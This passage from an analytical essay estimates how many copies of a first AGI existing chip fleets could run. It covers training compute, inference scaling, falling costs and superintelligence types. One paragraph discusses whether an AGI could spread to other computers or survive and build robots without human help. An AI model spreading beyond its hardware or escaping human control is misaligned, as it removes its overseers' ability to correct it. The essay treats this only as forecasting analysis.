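devrandom's figure of 1.2 million for Llama 3 70B is nearly nine times higher, although the model trained on slightly less data. The formula shows what happened. With 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens and 40 tokens per second, a count of 1.2 million corresponds to a training time of about 11 days. The cluster was much bigger than a 70-billion-parameter model required, and as a footnote to the post mentions, Meta was also training a model of 400 billion parameters. If Meta had used a cluster just large enough to train the smaller model in 100 days, that cluster could have run about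 130,000 instances.

According to a comment on the AI Impacts blog, a single training run could take the world from nobody having a certain level of capability to anyone with the model's parameters running many copies. In Shulman and Sandberg's argument, there is no such jump if hardware is the limiting factor.

By the same calculation, the first AGI would be scarce only if a single instance used all 6.9 million tokens per second. A system in which huge numbers of models check and correct one another could conceivably use that many, but no one runs a language model in anything like that way for ordinary work.

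### Reinforcement learning and memory

Developers no longer train only on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating an attempt takes 2N FLOP per token and learning from it takes another 6N, so each token takes 8N instead of 6N. If the model practises on R tokens after reading D, the count becomes

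instances = (3D + 4R) / (Ts)

With R equal to D and the same 100 days, the count rises from 139,000 to 324,000, because the developer needs more than twice as many chips to finish on time. (If the developer has a fixed number of chips, training takes longer and the count stays where it was.)

Reinforcement learning also has an effect in the other direction, because it tends to produce models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If keeping up with a person takes 500 tokens per second instead of 50, the number of instances falls from 324,000 to about 32,000.

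Reading from memory reduces the count further. During training, a chip processes long stretches of text at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the model's parameters from memory. When the model is running, the chip must reread them for every token. Instances that run together can share these reads, but the chip must also read a separate cache for each instance, which stores intermediate results about the text so far.

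Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much difference this makes. It models Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a rack has to serve about 870 users at once before arithmetic becomes the limit. With 25,000 tokens of input, about 130 users are enough, because arithmetic grows faster than memory traffic as texts get longer. Epoch AI then adjusted its calculations to fit 111 real tests. The chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth.

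The institute applied the result to all GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Instances at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 400 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 120 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 million |

Output is lower by a factor of 40 for the longest texts than for the shortest. An AGI doing somebody's job would be closer to the bottom row, since it would have to keep track of a large program or months of correspondence. If the same factor applied to the 139,000 instances, about 3,500 would remain. The true figure could be lower, because the formula ignores the computation needed to read the input, which even short requests require.

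For this reason, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, uses memory bandwidth rather than FLOP/s to estimate how many AI research agents a company could run. Chip makers are responding to the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The penalty for long texts may therefore be smaller by the time AGI arrives.

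### Three cases on one fleet

The formula 3D / (Ts) assumes that the AGI is a language model. Without that assumption, the count is the hardware's FLOP/s divided by the running requirement, and the running requirement could be almost anything. The largest training run whose size is publicly known is that of xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Doing that in 100 days takes hardware that delivers 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If a run of this size produced an AGI, the same hardware could run:

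| Running requirement (FLOP/s) | Instances | How long the training compute could run one AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5.8 million | 1.6 million years |
| 10¹⁵ | 58,000 | 16,000 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 580 | 160 years |
| 10²¹ | 0.06 | 6 days |

The chips are the same in every row. They are abundant in the first three rows but too weak in the last, where the AGI would take almost six days to do what a person does in an eight-hour working day. The hardware could run exactly one copy of an AGI that needed 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

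Most of the estimates in the previous section fall in or near the first three rows, from Byrnes's limit of 10¹⁴ to the Metaculus median of 3 × 10¹⁷. A requirement of 10²¹ would correspond to a model with 10¹⁹ parameters producing 50 tokens per second, a size that Wright and colleagues thought possible.

The right-hand column, which shows how long one AGI could run on the computing that trained it, gives a reason to doubt the last row. Dividing that time by the 100 days of training gives the number of instances the hardware can run at once. The hardware can therefore be too weak for even one instance only if the AGI learned everything it knows from less than 100 days' worth of its own running. In the last row, the figure is six days. No person learns that fast, and language models need far more experience than people do. The row makes sense only for a system assembled after training, such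 as ten million copies of a smaller model that must work together to match one human.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that training a human brain, from newborn to competent 20-year-old engineer, takes about 20 times as much computing as running it for a year of the engineer's work. He contrasts this with an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that the same ratio might be several hundred million for AI. Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the difference.

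The language model in the worked example falls between the two, with a ratio of about 38,000. A higher ratio means that the training hardware can run more instances. A developer that trained a human-like learner in 100 days would have to fit 20 years of experience into that time, which takes as much hardware as running 73 instances at once. With Karnofsky's ratio, the number would be around a billion. Better learning algorithms therefore shrink the surplus, but the developer of an AGI that learned as efficiently as a person could still run dozens of copies.

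### What developers have now

A developer also controls far more hardware than a single training run uses. The usual unit for comparing fleets is the H100-equivalent, which measures a chip's rated speed against that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts one H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, using 8-bit numbers. The estimates for the end of 2025 in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* count the chips each developer uses, whether it owns them or rents them:

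| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because both companies also use their chips for advertising, recommendations or cloud customers, and outsiders can only guess at the split.

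The largest single sites have grown just as fast, with the record doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI lists a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents as the largest in August 2024 and Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000, as the largest in late May 2026. Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July 2026 and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Chips take months to install, so probably only 12 to 16 million were working. The five developers in the table together used less than half of those.

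The next table shows how many instances three of these fleets could run if their chips reached a third of their rated speed, a round number that allows for the losses Epoch AI measured.

| Hardware | 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²¹ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site, May 2026 | 50 million | 500,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 110 million | 1.1 million | 11,000 | 1.1 |
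| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 1.3 billion | 13 million | 130,000 | 13 |

With a running requirement of 10²¹, the largest site could not run one AGI at human speed, and OpenAI could barely run one. With any of the lower requirements, OpenAI had enough hardware at the end of 2025 to run thousands.

The figure in OpenAI's row is about 20 times the earlier figures for a 100-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a run of that size would occupy only about a twentieth of the company's chips. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers, and in 2024 it used most of its research computing for experiments rather than final training runs. This division of computing also departs from Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case, in which the first AGI fills the largest machine its makers can afford.

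If the first AGI's developer also trains it on a twentieth of its fleet, the 139,000 instances in the worked example become 2.8 million. The fortyfold reduction for long texts lowers that to 70,000. I would not put much weight on either number, but both are far greater than one.

These chips will already be in use when AGI arrives. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for AI output is 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second and grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it grows 3.4-fold. A developer can reassign the chips that serve its customers, but it loses the revenue they bring in. If OpenAI had finished an AGI at the end of 2025 and kept serving all its customers, it would have had about half its chips left to run the AGI, which halves the figures in OpenAI's row.

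The figures will also be out of date by the time AGI arrives. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to its overview, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, in the form of chips it makes with Google. That is more than OpenAI's whole fleet nine months earlier. *Compute Forecast* projected a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year from their 2025 level, the total will reach about 50 million at the end of 2026 and 140 million a year later, so the projection now looks slightly low.

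### Counting minds instead of AGIs

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Rethink Priorities researcher Shiller uses a different method and gets numbers of a similar size. He estimates there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% range that covers several powers of ten. He makes one estimate from the demand for various uses of AI, and another from the supply of chips and the share that might go to digital minds.

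Shiller and devrandom count different things. Shiller defines a digital mind as an AI system with enough of certain traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to learn and general intelligence. Even an unintelligent system would qualify if it had a coherent personality and could learn from its surroundings. He expects most digital minds to be virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in games, few of which would have to do a scientist's job.

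Shiller also counts the roles that AIs fill rather than the copies running at a given moment. If one model on one cluster talks to a hundred people as a hundred virtual friends, he counts a hundred minds. A virtual friend that someone talks to for ten minutes a day is active 1/144 of the time. Three hundred million such friends would need only about two million instances running at once, if people spread their conversations evenly over the day. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could already run several times that many, even with the longest texts.

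This fits Shiller's view that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds, and that people's interest in having them around will matter more. It supports the view that hardware will be abundant for systems like today's, but doesn't show that it will be abundant for an AGI that needs much more computing power to run.

### A small group with a new algorithm

All these fleets belong to large companies, but the first AGI might come from somewhere else. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes a scenario common in discussions of AI a decade or two ago, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. The post's subtitle calls this a "brain in a box in a basement". The team could be a university group or start-up, either of which Byrnes suggested in 2023 might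 reach AGI first.

Suppose the group has 100 H100s, again running at a third of their rated speed. If an AGI needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the group can run 660 instances. If it learns as efficiently as a person and can learn from many experiences in parallel, those chips can give it 20 years of experience in 11 days. If it learns like the language model in the worked example, training takes 58 years. If it needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the chips can't run even one instance at human speed, and giving it 20 years of experience takes 30 years.

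So the scenario requires an AGI that is cheap to run and learns from little data. If both held, money would not be much of an obstacle. Byrnes noted in 2023 that anyone could rent eight A100s, Nvidia's previous generation of chips, for less than $10 an hour. At that rate, renting 100 A100s for 100 days would have cost about $300,000.

A small group would probably also have surplus hardware, though much less than OpenAI. To give an AGI 20 years of experience in one year of training, the group would need enough hardware to run 20 instances. With hardware for only one, the training would take 20 years. The world's stock would be far larger, since chips equivalent to 20 million H100s could run 130 million such AGIs. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the group would have to rent most of its additional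 hardware from a few companies, or steal it.

However, a new algorithm might not run well on existing chips. hippke warns that if AGI depends on a special type of processing unit, older hardware is useless for it and the overhang is smaller until factories have made enough of the new units. In a mild example from chess, programs that use neural networks lose more strength on slow, old processors than classical programs do. An algorithm as sparse as the brain would have similar trouble on today's AI chips.

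Byrnes is right that people try far more ideas on small clusters than on giant ones, but large companies run many small experiments too. OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments, and a company with a million chips can try thousands of ideas at once on a few hundred chips each. If a small experiment turns up a much better algorithm, a large company may well be the one running it. That company would then have an AGI that needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and hardware built for something far more demanding. OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 could run more than 11 million instances of such an AGI.

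## If the hardware is too weak or only just enough

At a hardware ratio of 0.01, an AGI takes 100 days to do the thinking a person does in one. A question that would take a person an hour takes it four days, and a person's working year, about 2,000 hours, takes it 23 years of running day and night. Such a system is too slow for conversation, or for any job in which people are waiting for the next step.

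The cost would be a bigger problem than the delay. Suppose the developer's computing costs $10 billion a year (a round number, not an estimate), or about $1.1 million an hour. At a hundredth of human speed, eight hours of human-level work would occupy every chip for 800 hours and cost about $900 million, while a person of the same ability might charge $1,000.

### Problems worth waiting for

An AGI does roughly what people can do, so the owner of a slow one would normally hire a person instead. The owner would keep the AGI for problems that no available person can solve, or whose answers are worth almost any price. AI systems have uneven abilities, so an AGI that is only passable at most jobs might be better than anyone alive at mathematics. Some answers also keep their value however late they arrive. For example, a cheaper way to run the AGI would benefit every later copy.

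A developer can have a model write very long answers to a few questions, but doing so for every question would take far too much computing. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares the computing needed to train and run a model in an essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He considers a model trained on 10 trillion tokens that normally writes answers of 1,000 tokens. By his rough accounting, it has to write about ten billion such answers before running it takes as much computing as training it did. If the developer asks only one question, the answer can run to trillions of tokens before the project's total computing rises noticeably.

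In a year of continuous running, an AGI at a ratio of 0.01 does 88 hours of thinking, or about two working weeks. It can't do much to improve itself in that time, so its developer still depends on human researchers and existing AI tools for better software, and on suppliers for more chips. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg described a limit where hardware growth sets the pace. Better software loosens that limit, because halving the computing power needed to run the AGI raises the ratio as much as doubling the number of chips.

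More chips also need more electricity. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, which would draw about 2 gigawatts at somewhat over a kilowatt for each chip and its cooling. If that fleet had a ratio of 0.01, running one AGI at human speed would take 100 times as many chips and about 200 gigawatts, around two-fifths of average US electricity use. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so a developer this far short of hardware would probably make faster progress on software at first.

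An AGI this scarce would be easier to control. It couldn't spread to other people's computers, because hardly any would be powerful enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes asks whether an AGI could survive without people to keep the power on and make new chips. He can imagine an AGI with one server and one robot body building more robots out of old car parts, but that wouldn't work if each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips to control it.

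### How long reasoning could make the first AGI scarce

Training a language model leaves its developer with enough chips to run thousands or millions of copies, so it isn't obvious how a ratio of 0.01 could arise. It would most likely happen if a model had to reason at enormous length to reach human level.

Developers can get better answers by training a larger model on more data, or by letting an existing model do more work on each question. The existing model can write out more steps, or make many attempts and choose the best. This second approach is called inference scaling, because AI researchers call running a trained model *inference*. It became prominent in September 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 and showed that the model's score on a difficult mathematics test rose as it used more computing per question.

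Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this approach would reduce the number of copies a developer can run when a new model is ready. In the earlier formula, 3D / (Ts), longer reasoning raises s, the tokens per second that each instance needs. A model that needs a hundred times more inference to reach a given ability can start work on only 1% as many tasks as an equally able model that needs no extra reasoning. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies, each producing 10 words per second. A hundredfold increase in reasoning would reduce that to 3,000 copies.

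Limited hardware could make the AI systems slower instead of fewer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI systems to run in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Ord replies that systems that get their intelligence from inference scaling may be slower than people. The total work done per day is the same whether the systems are fewer or slower.

How scarce the first AGI would be depends on how much extra reasoning it takes to replace a given amount of training. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much computing per answer improves a model about as much as five times as much training. Suppose an AGI needs the improvement that would come from 1,000 times as much training compute as today's models receive. Developers usually scale up parameters and data equally, so getting that improvement from training alone would mean a model with 32 times as many parameters, which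 would need 32 times as much computing per token. Getting it from reasoning alone would take about 19,000 times as much computing per answer.

The difference is easiest to see from a common starting point, such as the 70,000 instances that a developer's whole fleet could run in the earlier example with long texts:

| Source of the improvement | Training compute | Computing per answer | Instances |
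|---|---|---|---|
| More training, on a fleet 1,000 times larger | 1,000 times as much | 32 times as much | 2.2 million |
| Longer reasoning, on the same fleet | Unchanged | 19,000 times as much | About 4 |

In the bottom row, a huge fleet is roughly enough for one AGI, and a further hundredfold increase in reasoning would lower the ratio to about 0.04. The developer would also reach AGI without building the larger fleet, so AGI reached by this route could be early as well as scarce.

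The rule of thumb may not hold for a factor as large as 19,000. Ord notes that the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few powers of ten, and in that case longer reasoning would not produce AGI. But on one test, OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, used 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model, and its scores were still rising.

Ord also expects each tenfold increase in reasoning to multiply the cost of using a model by up to ten. The first human-level systems might then cost more than the people they could replace. Their owners couldn't earn large profits to spend on chips for more copies, so the feedback that many people expect after AGI would start late. In the meantime, safety researchers could study the systems, and governments could see demonstrations before the technology had much effect. Stealing the model would also be less attractive,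 because the thief would still have to pay to run it.

However, a system that needs a lot of computation can sometimes be used to train one that needs much less. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Its network suggested moves, a search that ran the network thousands of times found better ones, and training then taught the network to suggest the better moves without the search. After 40 days of this cycle, the program had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Without search its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Ord thinks the same cycle might work for language models but isn't sure, because the gains might level off quickly, each new model might need many more parameters, or the engineering might take years. If it did work, a developer could use its hardware for long reasoning during training and end up with an AGI that needed much less hardware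 to run.

### What good answers cost

OpenAI's o3 shows how expensive a new ability can be and how quickly the price can fall. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed the model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. According to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), the preview scored 75% at $200 a puzzle and 88% at more than $1,000. People usually solve these puzzles in minutes, so using the model cost much more than paying a person.

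By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro could score 75% at $0.49 a puzzle, about 400 times less. In 2026 its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 98% at $0.52, a result verified by the foundation behind the test. That beat the preview's best score at roughly a two-thousandth of the price. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 77.1% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, at $0.96 a puzzle, up from the previous version's 31.1%.

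Most prices have fallen more slowly. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues collected a large dataset of the cost of running AI models on standard tests. The price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. To isolate the contribution of better software, they looked only at openly available models, where competition keeps prices near cost, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left a factor of about 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8 for a similar factor, so the figure is still very uncertain.

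At the same time, the price of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. AGI will first appear at the frontier, where prices have been rising, but it will then become a fixed ability, and the price of those has been falling. An AGI could easily be unaffordable at first and become cheap a few years later.

Epoch AI made this its main reply to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agrees that long reasoning is expensive in the short run but doubts that it will stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini took 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more with GPT-5.2, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. If a difficult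 programming job costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, and the price falls tenfold each year, the job will cost $500 after two years.

In its reply, Epoch AI also questions Ord's estimate, based on OpenAI's o1 charts, that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more reasoning. If Ord is right, training is a poor substitute for reasoning, and whoever runs the model would still bear the hardware burden. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, that the charts had few data points, and that a better training method has since shown more than twice the improvement for the same increase in computing, though at a much smaller scale. The 10,000 figure is therefore very uncertain. But Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning productive, and Ord's scarcity argument depends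 mostly on that point.

Epoch AI admits that the falling prices may overstate the technology's progress. Developers often make a cheap model by training it to imitate an expensive one, and such models tend to do better on tests than in real use. A model below a certain size also probably can't be a capable agent, however good its training.

Prices per token are even less reliable as a guide. The median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), but a model that uses a hundred times as many tokens can still cost more to run. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to measure the price of a completed task, adjusted for quality, and could not determine whether it had risen or fallen since April 2025. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models that offered the best value, so this is little evidence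 that prices have stopped falling.

#### The price of an hour's work

The most useful figure for comparing an AGI with a worker is the cost of having an AI do an hour of a person's work. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), took this figure from a chart by METR, a research group that measures how long a programming task can be before an AI agent fails at it half the time. A human engineer cost $120 an hour. At their most economical, the AI agents did an hour of human work for between $0.40 (xAI's Grok 4) and $40 (o3).

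The agents became much more expensive near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much in total. o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of an hour and a half, and it failed half the time. Ord warns that the chart included only a handful of models and that METR was still estimating the prices of OpenAI's models, so the true costs may be several times lower.

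Longer tasks should cost more, because people charge more for them too. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that many discussions of rising AI costs miss this. If a new model does a job twice as long for twice the money, its hourly cost hasn't changed and developers can repeat the improvement indefinitely. Progress is worrying when the AI's cost rises as a share of what a person would charge. The post says most progress in 2025 probably didn't raise that share, but it illustrates this with invented data. Ord found that models capable of longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, which is some evidence that it did, though the correlation was weak.

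Redwood Research's distinction is the right one for the hardware ratio, because the running requirement also measures computing per hour of human-level work. If a task takes longer but needs the same computing per hour, the ratio doesn't change.

An AGI can be too expensive to compete with people even when its developer has enough hardware to run thousands of copies. If an AGI costs $350 an hour to run, three times as much as the engineer, the developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing can still run about 3,300 of them. Few customers would rent one at that price, but the developer could use all 3,300 for AI research. For this developer, the AGI costs the same as the engineer when the hardware ratio is about 9,500. Ord's argument that the first AGIs may cost more than human labour is therefore plausible at ratios in the thousands. For the ratio to be near or below 1, an AGI would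 have to be thousands of times more expensive than that.

Current hardware is also far from that point. A report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could hold 33 to 171 million agents at once, all running the best models. If each AGI needed as much memory as 10,000 of those agents, the world could run 3,300 to 17,100 AGIs.

#### Open problems in mathematics

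Somebody might reserve an expensive AGI for work such as unsolved mathematical problems, and the cost of having AI attempt them is now public. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collected 68 open conjectures connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, any of which would merit a paper in a good journal if solved. Five AI models had one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

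OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247, in about 15 hours each. The other four models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports that further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. Successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. But most of the money went on failed attempts, so the total cost was over $220,000, or $44,000 per problem solved.

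At Ord's rate for an engineer, $44,000 pays for about nine weeks of work. That is cheap, since mathematicians had studied most of these problems extensively over decades, but 63 problems remained unsolved at every price Epoch AI tried. Requiring a Lean proof probably raises the cost. For an earlier result by an OpenAI model, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

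Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that AI companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used, so we can tell little from the number of solutions about what they cost. Still, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a $100,000 query would be worthwhile if it could settle an open research question that a $100 query couldn't, and problems like these give that idea some support. In that case, a very scarce AGI might produce a few important discoveries years before AGIs were common.

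### One more worker

When the ratio is 1, the developer can run one AGI at human speed. It doesn't sleep, so it can work 168 hours a week instead of 40 and do the work of about four people. If it occupies a fleet that costs $10 billion a year, it costs $1.1 million an hour, against the engineer's $120, which makes it far too expensive as a replacement for four engineers.

A small group whose 100 rented chips can run exactly one AGI would be much better off. At the rental price Byrnes quoted in 2023, the hardware costs no more than $125 an hour, close to the engineer's rate. But the group won't be limited to one AGI for long. The world already has millions of suitable chips, and the group can run more copies as soon as someone lends it money and a cloud company supplies the chips.

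The great advantage of software over people is that its skills can be copied. A company that teaches an AGI law can save the result and run as many copies as its hardware allows. If the hardware can run only one instance at human speed, this advantage is small. The developer could save versions trained as a lawyer, a chip designer and a chemist and switch between them, which would be useful for a project that needs each of them occasionally. It could also run a hundred instances at once, but each would run at a hundredth of human speed, so the total amount of thinking would be the same.

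If the first AGI is a model like today's, this case may not last even a day. Copies that run together can share memory reads, so hardware that can barely run one copy could probably run several more. This doesn't help if the AGI already consists of thousands of reasoning processes running in parallel, because those processes would already be sharing memory reads.

One additional worker makes very little difference to the pace of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the staff of AI laboratories grows by about 140% a year. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers hires another 1,400 in a year, or nearly four a day. An AGI that works around the clock adds about as much labour as the people hired in one day. Even those 1,400 people won't make research 2.4 times as fast, because some steps have to follow others and experiments take time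 to run.

Using the AGI as a researcher could slow the laboratory down, because the human staff need chips to test their ideas. If the AGI takes up the whole fleet, the developer gains the labour of four people but stops everyone else's experiments. A sensible developer would run the AGI occasionally, on questions where it was clearly better than the staff, and use the chips for experiments the rest of the time. This argument is stronger at a ratio of 0.01.

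Counting researchers could be misleading if progress depends on rare insights, as Sandberg thought. One exceptional scientist can sometimes do what a thousand ordinary ones can't, and an AGI with an unusual combination of knowledge might see something everyone else had missed. But an AGI that is only about as good as a capable person is no more likely to do this than any new recruit to the laboratory, and it doesn't have the hardware to compensate by thinking faster or trying many ideas in parallel. So for a typical AGI at a ratio of 1, takeoff depends on how fast the ratio grows.

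### Whether either case would last

Perhaps none of this matters, because neither case would last long. If the price of a fixed ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, an AGI that is a hundred times too expensive becomes affordable in two to three years, even if the developer's budget stays the same. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a more cautious rate, with the computing cost of a given workload falling by a factor of 4 each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Growing fleets of chips would shorten the wait further.

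These figures make permanent scarcity unlikely. But even two or three years of scarcity is longer than an entire fast takeoff, which lasts months or less. AGIs would also still have little effect just after the ratio passes 1, because ten of them do the work of only about 40 people at a laboratory that employs thousands. With a tenfold improvement each year, going from a ratio of 0.01 to a ratio of 1,000 takes five years, which is enough time for governments and companies to do a lot if they know what is coming.

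The wait could also be longer than the trends suggest. Genewein and colleagues say that more advanced AIs may need much more computing, and that competition may force people to keep using the most expensive ones. In cyber-defence, for example, cheaper AI helps attackers as much as defenders, so both sides use more of it. A developer may also have better uses for new chips than running the AGI, such as training its successor.

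*Agent Economics* gives a more mathematical reason. Suppose an agent has a half-life h, so that its chance of finishing a task without a fatal mistake halves with every h hours of human work the task contains. A task of length t then takes 2^(t/h) attempts on average. If the AI costs c per hour of human work and a person costs w, the AI is cheaper only when

t < h × log₂(w / c)

If the AI has a half-life of two hours and costs $12 an hour, while a human costs $120, the limit is 6.6 hours. Cutting the AI's price tenfold only doubles the limit to 13.3 hours. A month's work would exceed the limit at any likely price, so falling prices alone would take an extremely long time to make this agent a substitute for an employee.

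The post's model was later revised after a comment from Ord, and its main assumption is too pessimistic. An agent can check its work as it goes and return to the last correct step, as people do, instead of starting over. Better training has also lengthened the tasks that agents can finish, which raises h directly. The argument does apply to an AGI that reaches human level only by making huge numbers of independent attempts. For such a system, hardware would stay scarce until somebody made each attempt more reliable.

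In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicts an appreciable slowing of AI progress from 2027 onwards, with less effect in 2026. He adds that results on tests that don't account for cost, such as METR's, may keep improving even as the cost of achieving them rises sharply. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so an AGI that needed a whole fleet of machines would not appear there.

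If costs fall tenfold a year, an AGI that is a hundred times too expensive for general use would become affordable to everybody about two years later. Whether there is a period when AGIs exist but are scarce therefore depends partly on whether someone will pay for one early. Buying early would do little to delay widespread AGI and might hasten it, because a working example would attract investment and show other developers that the method works. It would also let safety researchers study a real AGI while only one existed.

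## If the hardware is far more than enough

At a hardware ratio of 1,000, a developer has a thousand times the computing power that one AGI needs to think at human speed. The developer can run one AGI faster, run more of them, or run one that is larger or thinks for longer about each question. These options match the three kinds of superintelligence Bostrom describes in his book. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any current person or organisation. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

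Extra chips add copies of an AGI much more readily than they add speed. If every use of the surplus were equally easy, most developers should choose speed. One AGI at 1,000 times human speed could do the jobs of a thousand human-speed AGIs one after another, and it would never have to wait for a colleague or explain its findings to one.

### How fast one AGI could think

The argument for enormous speed-ups starts with how slow neurons are. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles per second, ten million times faster. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, and signals between chips travel more than a million times as fast. A machine that did the brain's work in the same number of steps, with each step a million times shorter, would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds. In the ten seconds a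 person might take to answer its question, it could do almost four months of thinking.

The weak point is the phrase "the same number of steps", because a step of the brain involves far more work than a processor cycle. Billions of neurons can act at once in one two-hundredth of a second, each combining signals from thousands of others, while a processor cycle completes a round of simple arithmetic on numbers that have already reached the arithmetic units. A chip therefore needs a great many cycles to reproduce one step of the brain, and it spends much of that time moving data.

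Adding chips can speed up a language model only up to a point, because some of its work has to happen in order. The model can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one, and to produce each token, it passes data through a fixed sequence of layers (Llama 3 70B has 80). For every layer, the chip has to fetch parameters from memory. Spreading the model over more chips gives each chip less to fetch, but the chips then have to exchange results before the next layer can begin. If each of the 80 layers needs two exchanges and each exchange takes a microsecond, a token takes at least 160 microseconds, so the model can't produce more than 6,250 tokens per second, however many chips it uses.

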